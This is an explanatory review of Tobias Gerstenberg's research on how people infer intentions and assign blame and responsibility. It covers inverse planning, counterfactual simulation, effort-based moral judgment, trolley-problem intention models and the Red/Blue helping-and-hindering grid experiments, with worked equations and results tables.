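# Tobias Gerstenberg's research on moral judgment, intentions and mental-state inference

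## Gerstenberg's question and the models behind it

Tobias Gerstenberg is a cognitive psychologist at Stanford University who studies how people decide what caused an outcome and who is responsible for it. He earned his doctorate at University College London under David Lagnado and then joined Joshua Tenenbaum's lab at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher, according to Stanford HAI's *Tobias Gerstenberg*. Stanford University's faculty profile, *Tobias Gerstenberg*, dates his time at MIT to 2013–2018 and the start of his Stanford post to 2018. He leads Stanford's Causality in Cognition Lab, which builds computational models of people's everyday reasoning and tests the models' numerical predictions in online experiments and eye-tracking studies. The lab has also begun to compare language models' judgments with people's.

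In his *Research Statement*, Gerstenberg splits holding someone responsible into two parts. An observer has to work out what causal role the person's action played in the outcome, which requires a model of how the world works. The observer also has to work out what the action reveals about the person's abilities, beliefs and intentions, which requires a model of how people work. If a driver hits a pedestrian, for example, the observer uses the first model to judge from speeds and braking distances whether a slower car would have stopped in time, and the second to judge whether the driver was careless or hit the pedestrian deliberately.

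Psychologists already knew that factors such as intention affect blame. Gerstenberg argues that their theories don't specify exactly how these factors work, and that the precise tools for describing cause and effect, such as networks of variables with probabilities attached, are too simple to capture what people think about when they blame someone. His research aims to be precise while also capturing these thoughts, and it builds on existing models of how people infer mental states and judge causes.

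### From actions back to goals

The mental-state inference in Gerstenberg's models comes from Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models in which an observer infers beliefs, desires and goals from actions, assuming that people act roughly rationally. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out the framework for simple animated figures in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and tested it in detail against people's judgments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

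The term "inverse planning" is based on an analogy with vision. Seeing recovers a scene from an image, which reverses what computer graphics does. Similarly, an observer infers a person's goal from their actions, which reverses the planning that led from the goal to those actions. Many different goals could explain the same few steps, so the observer also needs a prior sense of which goals are likely.

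The forward direction comes first. An agent in situation s has a goal g and several actions to choose from. Each action a has a value Q(s, a, g): the reward, net of costs, that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plans sensibly afterward. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. People slip up and dither, so the models use a more forgiving rule, known as softmax:

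P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

The left side is the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in situation s. The sum on the right runs over every available action a′, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) sets how consistently the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, so the goal makes no difference. At high values the agent nearly always takes the best action.

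The observer then runs this backward with Bayes' rule:

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, g) · P(g | s)

Here P(g | s) is the prior, the observer's belief about the goal before seeing the action, and P(g | a, s) is the belief after seeing it. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms for each possible goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

In an invented example, Red wants to reach a star, but a box blocks the way. Only Blue can move boxes. Blue may be a helper or a hinderer, and the observer gives each a prior of 0.5. Q for pulling the box away is 2 for a helper and −2 for a hinderer, Q for staying put is 0 for both, and β is 1. A helper then pulls the box away with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and a hinderer does so with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1), or 0.12. Since the priors are equal, seeing Blue pull the box away raises the observer's belief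 that Blue is helping to 0.88. If Blue then pulls away a second box with the same values, that belief rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

The answer depends a good deal on β. With β at 0.5, the first pull would raise the belief only to 0.73, and with β at 0 the belief would stay at 0.5, because random behavior carries no information about goals. Researchers typically choose β to fit participants' answers, which may partly explain why a model fits them well.

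### How well this matches people

In Baker and colleagues' first maze experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with a wall in the middle and three marked goals, A, B and C. The cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. In the model, a straight step or standing still carried a penalty of 1 and a diagonal step a penalty of √2, so a rational alien should keep moving along the shortest route. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

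Some walls had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around such a wall, participants judged B a less likely goal well before the dot had turned toward any goal, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

A second group of 16 saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning, which differ in the kinds of goal the observer considers, with a rule of thumb on which the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward. These are the correlations with participants' average judgments:

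| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the rule of thumb comes within 0.01 of the best model. So a correlation of 0.97 alone is poor evidence that people reason backward through a plan. Better evidence comes from the trials where the dot's latest steps fit A and B equally well but its earlier path fits one better. After watching the dot go around a wall with a gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb gives them about equal ratings.

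No single version fits participants' judgments best in every experiment, which is also a little awkward. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behavior they have seen in a given experiment. Their calculations support this, since the version that best explained the dots' movements in each experiment also best matched participants' judgments. The explanation is sensible, but they offer it to account for a puzzle in their own results, so it needs a separate test. A clearer limitation is that the models assume the agent sees the whole maze, so its beliefs are always correct and only its goals are uncertain.

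The framework can represent helping if one agent's goal can be for another agent to get what it wants. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to scenes with several agents, so that an observer could infer from one figure's actions toward another whether it was trying to help or hinder.

### Rewards and costs

In the mazes, cost means distance. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes more broadly that, from a young age, people expect others to choose actions whose reward exceeds their cost. A plan's utility is U = R − C, where R is the reward it would bring and C is the cost of carrying it out. People expect an agent to pick the plan with the highest utility and to do nothing if every plan has negative utility. To allow for mistakes, the formal version uses the same softmax rule as before, with a noise parameter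 in place of β.

The subtraction explains why some choices are more informative than others. Someone who climbs to the top shelf for an orange when an apple is within easy reach probably likes oranges a lot. Someone who takes the nearest fruit might like it or might barely care. Turning something down, by contrast, is good evidence of not wanting it only when it takes no effort to get.

Even young children seem to reason this way. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, then cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each snack once, the children inferred that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, two-year-olds saw one puppet make a toy play music on the first try, while a second puppet needed several attempts. Both puppets then refused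 to help a parent with the toy, and the children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer. This simple moral judgment depends on the effort helping would have taken, since it would have been easy for the puppet that knew how.

The theory is called "naïve" because it describes people's intuitions about how others act. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say explicitly that it does not describe how people really act, and standard utility theory fails to predict behavior in many economic settings. A model can therefore predict an observer's judgment almost perfectly even when the observer is wrong about the person being judged.

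### Replaying the scene without the cause

Gerstenberg uses a separate model, the counterfactual simulation model, to establish what an action brought about. He developed it with Tenenbaum and others, and presents it in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (2024). It has three ingredients. The first is a generative model, a mental model of the situation that can produce events step by step, much as a video game's physics engine does. The second is an intervention, a change made to that model while everything else stays the same. The third is a simulation of what would have followed from the change.

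His standard case uses billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To test whether A caused B to go through, the model simulates the same scene without A and checks where B ends up. People can't be certain how B would have rolled, so the model adds random nudges to B's velocity from the moment the simulation departs from what happened, and repeats the simulation many times. In Gerstenberg's illustration, B misses the gate in three of four runs, so the model assigns a 75% probability that A caused B to go through.

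To test this, the researchers asked one group of participants whether A caused the outcome and another group whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 animations, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.96. That correlation alone could mean that both groups were responding to the same visible features of the collision, so the experiment also included pairs of clips with identical collisions that differed only in the path B would have taken without A. Participants said that A prevented B from going through the gate when B would otherwise have gone in, but not when an obstacle would have stopped B anyway. A rival theory based only on the forces between the balls must predict the same judgment for both clips, because the forces are the same.

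Eye movements support the same conclusion. While the balls were still approaching each other, participants who had to answer a causal question often looked along the path B would have taken without A, even though nobody had told them to imagine anything. Gerstenberg reports that about a quarter of rapid eye movements in the causal and counterfactual conditions landed near that path, compared with 8% when the question was only about where the ball ended up. This is the most direct evidence that people run such simulations, rather than merely giving answers that agree with them.

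Imagining the cause removed isn't always enough to explain participants' judgments. Suppose ball A knocks into a resting ball B, which knocks a third ball, E, into the gate. E would have gone in even without B, yet participants give B a fair amount of responsibility. Gerstenberg handles this with a second intervention, shifting B slightly to check whether E would have gone in a little differently. It would have, so B affected how E went in, though not whether it did. In the reverse case, B knocks A out of the way before A can block E. E goes in only because of B, but B never touches E, and participants give B a relatively low rating.

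Cases where one ball knocks the target in just before another would have are still a problem for the model. Participants are sure that the first ball was the cause. But the target would have gone in without it, so the model should give it a lower rating than people do. Gerstenberg leaves such cases unresolved.

### Meaning to help and actually helping

In the social world, the two halves of Gerstenberg's question can have different answers. He gives the example of a small child who tries to help with the groceries but most likely isn't helping yet. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg write in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that the child may make the trip slower than if the parent shopped alone.

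An observer using inverse planning will get the child's intention right. A child who keeps fetching tins and putting them in the cart is acting like someone who wants to help, and each additional tin makes the observer more confident of that. But the observer can't tell from the number of tins how the trip would have gone without the child. If the trip took 50 minutes and the parent alone would have needed 35, the child made it 15 minutes longer. To work this out, the observer has to simulate the trip without the child, as with the billiard balls, but the simulation now needs a model of how the parent would have shopped.

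## Inferring desire from effort and intention from choice

When someone causes harm, an observer often has to work out how much that person wanted the harm and whether they intended it. Gerstenberg and his collaborators have modeled both inferences. Effort is evidence of how much someone wanted an outcome, since a person who goes to a lot of trouble to hurt somebody probably wanted to. When an action has both a good and a bad effect, the person's choice is evidence of which effect they intended.

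### Judging by motion

The effort model is a response to the simpler idea in *Moral Kinematics* (Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin, 2012) that physical features of an event influence moral judgments because people use the same features to judge what caused what. These features include how far the culprit traveled and whether they touched the victim.

They made short animations set on a planet of cylinders and cones. Fireballs are harmless to cylinders but kill cones, and in every clip a cylinder's behavior leads to a cone touching a fireball. In one experiment, 16 students watched 15 pairs of clips and judged in which clip the cylinder behaved worse. Across all pairs, the physical features correctly predicted 80% of choices. Students judged the cylinder that pushed for longer to be worse in 92% of choices, and the one that traveled farther beforehand in 86%. Touching the victim mattered less than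 moving, since about four in five students thought a cylinder behaved worse when it stepped out of a cone's way and let it run into the fireball than when it stood still and the cone bounced off it into the fireball.

Iliev and colleagues accepted that people might use motion only as a clue to mental states, but doubted that this would explain all their results. In another experiment, 120 students read trolley-style stories that stated the actor's intention, and 61% still judged it worse to act on a stationary victim than on one already moving. This isn't decisive, because readers knew what the actor was trying to achieve but not how reluctantly, and they may have inferred less reluctance from setting someone in motion than from redirecting them. The actor's job had a larger effect than the motion did. Students judged an army officer's decision to sacrifice one subordinate for five less bad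 in 86% of the comparisons that included it.

### The effort model

In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) kept the fireballs but proposed an added step between the motion and the moral judgment, in which observers use the motion to infer what the agent wanted. Their videos show a blue agent, a green patient and a red fireball. The agent can see the fireball and touch it safely, while the patient can't see it and burns on contact. An agent that pushes the patient into the fireball therefore knows the patient will burn.

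The model applies the naive utility calculus, with its weighing of reward against cost, to an agent whose reward can depend on how the patient fares. If U_P is the patient's utility, R_A(U_P) is the reward the agent gets from it, and a hostile agent gets more reward as U_P falls. The observer's negative judgment of the agent, J(A), is proportional to the reward the agent gets from the harm. Nobody can see that reward directly, so the model substitutes the effort the agent spent:

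J(A) ∝ R_A(U_P), approximated by Σ c_A(a_t)

The term c_A(a_t) is the cost of the agent's action at time t, which the model calculates from the force the agent exerts and sums over every time step in the clip. An agent that exerts 3 units of force for four steps has a total of 12, and the model treats it as four times as bad as an agent that exerts the same force for one step, for a total of 3. Only effort directed at the harm counts, so an agent that runs in circles beforehand gets no extra blame.

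An earlier draft by Sosa and colleagues used effort alone. The published version also includes the agent's causal role, meaning whether the patient would have burned without the agent.

### Testing effort against motion

In Experiment 1, 46 participants compared 11 pairs of clips based on those of Iliev and colleagues. In 79% of choices, they judged the agent in the higher-effort clip to be worse, and a majority did so for ten of the 11 pairs. But an agent that exerts more effort usually travels farther or pushes for longer, so these results fit both theories.

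In the remaining pair, only 26% chose the higher-effort clip. This seems to be the pair in which one agent gives the patient a single long push and the other hits it twice. A different group later gave what appear to be the same two clips almost equal average effort ratings, 84 for the long push and 86 for the two hits. Perceived effort therefore can't explain such a lopsided preference. Perhaps participants saw the second hit as a sign of determination, which adding up the forces doesn't capture.

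The later experiments used ratings from 0 to 100, which allow a more demanding test. In Experiment 2, 83 people watched 17 clips and rated either the agent's effort or how bad the agent was. Experiment 3 had 20 clips and, after exclusions, 209 participants. Each of them answered a single question about every clip, concerning the agent's effort, its causal role, its responsibility or its badness. Sosa and colleagues then used several sets of predictors to account for the average moral ratings. These are the correlations:

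| Predictors | Badness, Experiment 2 | Badness, Experiment 3 | Responsibility, Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Causal role | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Effort and causal role | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Eight visual features | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

"Effort" here means the average effort rating from other participants. The physical calculation of effort correlated strongly with those ratings (0.91 in Experiment 2 and 0.90 in Experiment 3), but less strongly with judgments of badness (0.72 in both). Participants' effort ratings account for part of the gap between the force an agent exerts and the judgment people make.

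The causal component greatly affected responsibility judgments but barely affected badness judgments. This makes sense because an agent can be malicious without affecting the outcome. Experiment 2 included two clips in which, according to the causal model, the patient would have burned anyway. Participants rated the agent's effort at 6 and its badness at 35 in one clip, and its effort at 34 and its badness at 62 in the other.

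Experiment 2 doesn't support the mental-state account over visual features. The features had the higher correlation, but also more adjustable parameters. To account for this, the researchers also tested each set of predictors on ratings left out of the fitting, where the difference between the features and the combined model was well within the margin of error. A single yes-or-no feature, whether the agent moved at all, correlated with badness at 0.92, slightly better than rated effort.

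Experiment 3 provides better evidence. On ratings left out of the model fitting, effort and causal role together clearly predicted responsibility better than the visual features did, and effort alone clearly predicted badness better. Part of this advantage may come from the analysis, which let the weights on effort and causal role vary from person to person but held the weights on the visual features fixed. Fitting each participant separately avoids that problem, and in those fits the visual features did best for only eight of the 55 people who judged responsibility and six of the 52 who judged badness, compared with 18 of 41 in Experiment 2.

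None of the groups rated how much the agent wanted the harm, although inferring that desire is the step that distinguishes this theory from its rival. The experiments show that perceived effort predicts moral judgment, and desire is a plausible reason why. A more direct test would keep the agent's movements the same but change what participants can infer from them about its desires, for instance by telling participants that the agent had traveled the distance for some other purpose.

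### How much effort reveals about desire

Even for a perfectly rational agent, effort sets only a lower bound on expected reward. An agent that exerts 8 units of effort to cause harm must expect a reward of at least 8 units, but the reward could be far higher.

Suppose the observer initially thinks that any reward between 0 and 10 is equally likely. After seeing the agent exert 8 units of effort, the observer knows that the reward is between 8 and 10, with an average of 9. After seeing it exert 2, the observer knows only that the reward is between 2 and 10, with an average of 6. The agent that worked harder still seems to want the harm more, but four times the effort implies only one and a half times the desire, so a judgment proportional to effort would exaggerate the difference.

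With other starting beliefs, an observer may not even infer a stronger desire from greater effort. If the observer thinks that agents get a reward of either 1 or 9 from the harm, an effort of 2 already rules out 1, so the observer infers a reward of 9 whether the effort is 2 or 8.

The published results don't show whether judgments are strictly proportional to effort, because the researchers fitted lines that didn't have to pass through zero. On those lines, an agent that made no effort would get a badness rating of 38 in Experiment 2 and 18 in Experiment 3. Badness also rose more slowly at higher levels of effort in Experiment 2. It went from 35 to 62 between clips with effort ratings of 6 and 34, but only from 85 to 96 between clips with ratings of 55 and 86. The increase may have slowed because participants were nearing the top of the scale, or because moderate effort had already convinced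 them that the agent was malicious.

Low effort is particularly weak evidence of what an agent wants, because an agent standing right next to its victim needs little effort to cause harm, however much it wants to. Effort is therefore an imperfect measure of what the agent was trying to do. In the lab's 2026 study, Wu and colleagues found that inferred intention predicts responsibility better than effort does.

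The model also treats the patient as an innocent victim with no relevant thoughts. Kupfer et al. (2026) point out in *Mental states* that moral judgments depend on the patient's mental states too, including whether the patient consented.

### Which effects did the person intend?

An observer can't tell from effort alone which of an action's effects a person intended. Throwing a railway switch takes the same effort whether the person wants to save five people or kill one. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) developed a model that infers which effects were intended from whether the choice depended on them.

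They applied it to trolley problems. In the basic case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man, Hank, can divert it to a side track where it will kill one person. In the loop version, the side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the person on the side track and stops. Throwing the switch kills one person and saves five in both cases, but in the loop version, hitting the one person is the means of saving the others.

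The model represents Hank's situation as an influence diagram, a network that connects his decision to its effects and to the value he places on them. It finds the plan with the highest expected utility and the outcome Hank can foresee from it. Then it deletes an effect from the network and finds the best plan again. If the plan changes, Hank was acting partly because of that effect, so the model counts it as intended. If the plan stays the same, the effect is a foreseen side effect. The formal definition also requires the smallest set of effects that passes this test, which keeps irrelevant details out of the intention.

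Suppose saving the five is worth 5 to Hank, the man's death is worth −1, and the act of throwing the switch is worth −0.1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so Hank throws the switch whenever the total value of doing so is above 0.

| What the model deletes | Value of throwing, side track | Value of throwing, loop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| The five people | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| The man's death | 4.9 | 4.9 |
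| The trolley hitting the man | 4.9 | −0.1 |

Hank would not throw the switch if the five people weren't there, whether it leads to a side track or a loop, so he intends to save them. He would still throw it if the man were going to survive, so the death is a side effect. The two cases differ only in whether Hank intends to hit the man. On the side track, he would still divert the trolley if it weren't going to hit anyone there, so he does not intend to hit the man. On the loop, if the trolley were going to miss the man, it would go on to hit the five, so Hank would have no reason to throw the switch. He therefore intends to hit the man on the loop, but not to kill him.

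The distinction is very fine, since being struck by the trolley is what kills the man. But it gives a reason for the published finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the side track, even though the same number of people die.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also designed a case in which a single action is misleading on its own. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley toward more people, but the model predicts that a well-meaning agent will throw both switches and kill nobody, so an observer should judge the plan as a whole. The researchers expected people to find the first throw permissible, but left testing this to future work.

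### From intention to permissibility

An observer usually doesn't know what Hank wants, so the model generates many possible Hanks. Most want everyone to live, while a few want some or all of the people dead. Some value all lives equally, and others value a brother as much as 30 strangers. The model computes what each would do and discards those who would choose differently from the real Hank. The share of the remaining Hanks who intended to kill is the observer's estimate of the probability that the real Hank did.

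A second calculation turns this estimate into a permissibility judgment. Let h be the probability that Hank intended harm, and d the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

Permissibility = 0.8 / (1 + exp(−7 · (0.3 − h))) + 0.2 / (1 + exp(−0.3 · d))

The left-hand term, which has 80% of the weight, falls as a harmful intention becomes more likely, and the right-hand term rises with the number of lives saved. On the basic side track, d is 4. If the observer puts h at 0.1, the result is about 0.80, so roughly 80% of people should call the action permissible. If the observer puts h at 0.6, the result drops to 0.24, although just as many people survive.

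To test the model, 100 online participants read about 11 arrangements with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on the tracks. Hank threw the switch every time. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. When Hank's brother was involved, they also rated whether Hank valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

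Participants found diverting the trolley more permissible when it saved more lives, and less permissible when it killed Hank's brother instead of a stranger. A rule that only counts lives can't explain the second effect. Participants were most likely to infer an intention to kill when Hank saved no more lives than he took, or when he diverted the trolley toward his brother. Malice is a reasonable explanation if Hank sacrifices two strangers to save another stranger, but love is a better explanation if the person he saves is his brother.

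The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95. This is good evidence that people infer a person's motives by considering who would have made the same choice. It is much weaker evidence about means and side effects, because every arrangement in the experiment used the simple side track, where hitting someone is never a means of saving anyone else. For the loop, the researchers checked only whether the model's predictions matched the direction of earlier findings. If an observer were certain that Hank meant to harm the man on the loop (h = 1), the formula would reduce permissibility from 0.80 to 0.16, and the experiment provides no evidence of a drop that large.

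The causal order is also uncertain, because the same participants judged both permissibility and intention. Some may have decided that Hank acted wrongly and then attributed a bad intention to him. Participants may also have thought that Hank had a special duty to his brother, which would make killing him worse whatever Hank intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, later stated the test for intention more generally: a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. Effort put into causing harm counts against a person, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the sacrifice needed to avoid harm as an excuse. Their degree of blameworthiness starts with how much more likely the person's action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have. It then shrinks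 in proportion to the extra sacrifice the alternative would have required, relative to a number N that sets how much sacrifice matters. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's inaction, so the starting value is 1. If dying counts as a sacrifice of 9 and N is 10, Bob's blameworthiness is 1 × (10 − 9) / 10, or 0.1.

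## Combining intention with causal role

Gerstenberg's models of responsibility judgments add an estimate of what an action reveals about the person to an estimate of how much the action mattered to the outcome. In *Lucky or clever?* (2018), Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues used this idea to explain why people sometimes give more credit for a surprising success than for an expected one, and sometimes less. Participants gave a goalkeeper more credit for saving a shot to the corner the striker rarely chose, but gave a game-show contestant less credit for correctly guessing that a spinner would land on its less likely color.

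The explanation is that a success changes what the observer expects from the person in future. In the model, skilled players tend to foresee what will happen and succeed 81% of the time, average players go by the odds and succeed 58% of the time, and bad players tend to get it wrong and succeed 19% of the time. If an observer thinks the three types of goalkeeper are equally common, they expect a goalkeeper to save 53% of shots. An unlikely save raises this to 67%, and a likely one to only 65%. If the observer thinks 5% of contestants are skilled, 60% average and 35% bad, they expect 46% of guesses to be right. An unlikely correct guess raises this to 52%, but a likely one raises it to 55%, because betting against the odds is usually a sign of poor judgment.

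The causal half of the model is called pivotality and equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's choice to decide the outcome. If a candidate wins by one vote, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and pivotality is 1. If the candidate wins 5–2, one other supporter would have to switch sides first, so N is 1 and pivotality is 1/2.

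*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) applies the two-part account to committee votes. A vote is surprising if the member's party and the other members' votes don't explain it. It is important if it was close to decisive and few others voted the same way. In an experiment with 208 people and 170 voting scenarios, surprise and importance together predicted average responsibility judgments with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.76 for importance alone and 0.29 for surprise alone, so surprise, the measure of what a vote revealed about the member, added little.

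However, someone who votes for a policy presumably wants it to pass, so committee votes can't show how people judge someone who tries to help and fails.

### Red, Blue and the boxes

Wu and colleagues designed their 2026 study of helping and hindering to separate what someone intended from what they achieved. An agent called Red has a limited number of turns to reach a star on a grid, and boxes may be in the way. Only a second agent, Blue, can move a box, and only once per scenario. The two can pass through each other, so Blue can't block Red by standing in its path.

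Every turn costs Red 1 point. Reaching the star is worth 20 points, and running out of time d steps away is worth 20 × 0.9^d, or about 12 points at a distance of five steps. Red also gets a small bonus each turn for being near the star, so it has reason to get close even when it can't arrive. Blue's reward depends on Red's:

R_Blue = χ · R_Red − cost of Blue's action

Here χ (chi) is Blue's social goal. It is +1 if Blue wants to help and −1 if Blue wants to hinder.

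Blue can also have a presentational goal, which concerns how it appears to Red. If Blue wants to look helpful, it gets up to 13 extra points per turn, in proportion to how likely Red thinks it is that Blue is helping. A Blue that wants to hinder but look helpful therefore has reason to deceive Red.

To deceive Red, Blue has to reason about Red's beliefs. The model therefore has four levels of reasoning, each building on the one before:

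| Level | Agent | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Naive Red | Finds a route through the grid without considering Blue's goals |
| 1 | Naive Blue | Helps or hinders, assuming that Red is at level 0 |
| 2 | Sophisticated Red | Infers Blue's social goal from its moves, assuming that Blue is at level 1 |
| 3 | Sophisticated Blue | Helps or hinders while trying to influence what a level 2 Red believes |

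A sophisticated Red can wait for Blue to clear a path, which a naive Red would never do. But the sophisticated Red takes Blue's moves at face value, and a sophisticated Blue can exploit that.

### From the grid to a responsibility judgment

The same planning model produces both estimates. The intention score, computed by inverse planning, is the probability that Blue is helping, given all of its moves and even odds at the start.

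The counterfactual score comes from simulating the scene without Blue 1,000 times, with some randomness in Red's choices. It is the share of runs that end differently from what happened. The responsibility judgment is then a weighted sum:

Responsibility = a + w₁ × Intention + w₂ × Counterfactual

In Experiment 1, 200 people watched 30 scenarios with naive agents. Separate groups of 50 rated what Blue intended, whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, how much effort Blue exerted, and how responsible Blue was for the outcome. The model's scores correlated with the intention ratings at 0.93 and with the counterfactual ratings at 0.97. But the researchers predicted responsibility from the other groups' average ratings instead of the model's scores.

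They first recoded these ratings so that higher numbers always pointed toward more responsibility. The intention scale ran from 0 (definitely hindering) to 100 (definitely helping), and the counterfactual scale from 0 to 100 for how strongly participants agreed that Red would have succeeded without Blue. When Red succeeded, the researchers kept the intention rating and subtracted the counterfactual rating from 100. When Red failed, they did the reverse. The fitted equation was:

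Responsibility = 2.68 + 0.69 × Intention + 0.25 × Counterfactual

Suppose Red succeeds, and participants rate Blue's intention at 90 and Red's chances without Blue at 20. The recoded values are 90 and 80, and the predicted responsibility is 2.68 + 62.1 + 20, or about 85. If participants rate Red's chances without Blue at 95, the recoded counterfactual is 5 and the prediction falls to 66. Blue's predicted rating is then still about two-thirds of the maximum, because Blue meant well, even though it made almost no difference.

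### How much each part contributes

Wu and colleagues compared the combined model with several simpler ones, including a rule of thumb that uses only the outcome, the number of steps each agent took and how far the boxes moved. They dropped the effort question after Experiment 1. These are the correlations with average responsibility judgments:

| Predictors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
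| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | – |
| Visible features | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In Experiment 1, intention alone does nearly as well as the combined model. Adding the counterfactual reduces the typical error from 14.4 points to 11.8, a reliable but modest improvement. Individual scenarios provide stronger evidence for including it. In two of them, participants gave Blue similar ratings for intention and effort, and Red succeeded both times, but Red needed Blue's help in only one. Participants held Blue more responsible in that one, which intention can't explain.

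Effort predicted responsibility much less well than intention did, and its fitted weight was negative (−0.76), so more effort went with less responsibility. This is probably because an effort rating doesn't record what the effort was for. A Blue that works hard to block Red and fails, for example, is hardly responsible for Red's success. The result suggests that an observer needs to know the intention before effort is of much use, but it doesn't refute the effort model in *Moral dynamics*, which counts only effort directed at the harm.

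A gap in the design makes it harder to say how the two parts combine. In the scenario types listed for Experiments 1 and 2, Blue changes whether Red succeeds only when it means to. No scenario has a hostile Blue that accidentally causes Red to succeed, or a well-meaning Blue that causes Red to fail, like the child who slows down the grocery shopping. For a Blue with an intention rating of 90 that ruined an attempt Red would probably have completed (a counterfactual rating of 85), the fitted equation predicts a responsibility rating of 31. People might give a much lower rating if they consider causal role only when the outcome was intended, or a higher one if they find the blunder annoying.

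### When Blue deceives Red

In Experiment 2, 150 people judged 24 scenarios with sophisticated agents. In one, Blue walks to a box and picks it up as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Participants generally recognized the deception, and one wrote that Blue would "lure Red into a false sense" that help was coming. In this experiment, Blue could cause a failure mainly by changing what Red believed, and participants also held Blue responsible for failures caused this way.

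The combined model again did best, but the weights changed a lot, to 0.38 for intention and 0.55 for the counterfactual, with a constant of 5.24. For the helpful Blue in the worked example, the new equation predicts 83 when its help mattered, close to the earlier 85, but 42 when its help made almost no difference, down from 66.

Wu and colleagues note that participants were less certain in this experiment, with counterfactual ratings about 7 points closer to the middle of the scale and intention ratings about 2 points closer. They suggest that this led different people to rely on different factors. But that doesn't explain why the counterfactual gained weight, since uncertainty grew more for the counterfactual than for intention. The mix of scenarios also changed. Experiment 1 included some in which Blue's intention was deliberately unclear, while Experiment 2 had a larger share in which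 Blue affected the outcome. A factor that varies more across scenarios will usually explain more of the variation in ratings, so neither set of weights should be treated as a fixed feature of how people judge.

There were also large differences between people that the averages don't show. In Experiment 1, the combined model fit best for 30 of the 50 people who judged responsibility. In Experiment 2, it fit best for only 14 of 50, while the counterfactual alone fit best for about 20 and intention alone for about 15. A model can therefore match the average judgment very well even if most individuals rely on one factor.

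Some of these people may have weighed both factors but seen the scenarios differently from everyone else. The individual fits couldn't show this, because they used other participants' average ratings of intention and counterfactuals. Using separate groups prevented people's views of Blue's responsibility from influencing their ratings of its intention, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether people's responsibility judgments follow from their own inferences. Langenhoff and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment where 50 people answered every question themselves. Importance alone best explained the responsibility judgments of 31 people, and importance and surprise together best explained those of 11. So relying mainly on one factor seems common even when researchers use each person's own ratings.

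### Blaming Red

In Experiment 3, participants judged how responsible Red was for its own failure. The same Red and Blue played two rounds on the same grid, and Red always failed in the second. In half of the 12 scenarios, Blue pulled a box aside in both rounds, but Red used the opening only in the first and took a different route in the second. In the other half, Red chose the same path in both rounds, and Blue blocked it each time. Fifty participants saw both rounds, and another 50 saw only the second.

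Red's average responsibility was 44.0 among people who saw only the second round and 72.7 among those who saw both. Blue's fell from 59.5 to 49.9. The fitted regression gives approximate averages for each type of scenario:

| Who is judged | Saw the second round only | Saw both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Red, when Blue helps | 67 | 84 |
| Red, when Blue hinders | 21 | 61 |
| Blue, when it helps | 28 | 31 |
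| Blue, when it hinders | 91 | 69 |

The biggest change is in how responsible people hold Red when Blue hinders it. Once they know that Blue has hindered Red before, they hold Red nearly three times as responsible, and Blue less responsible.

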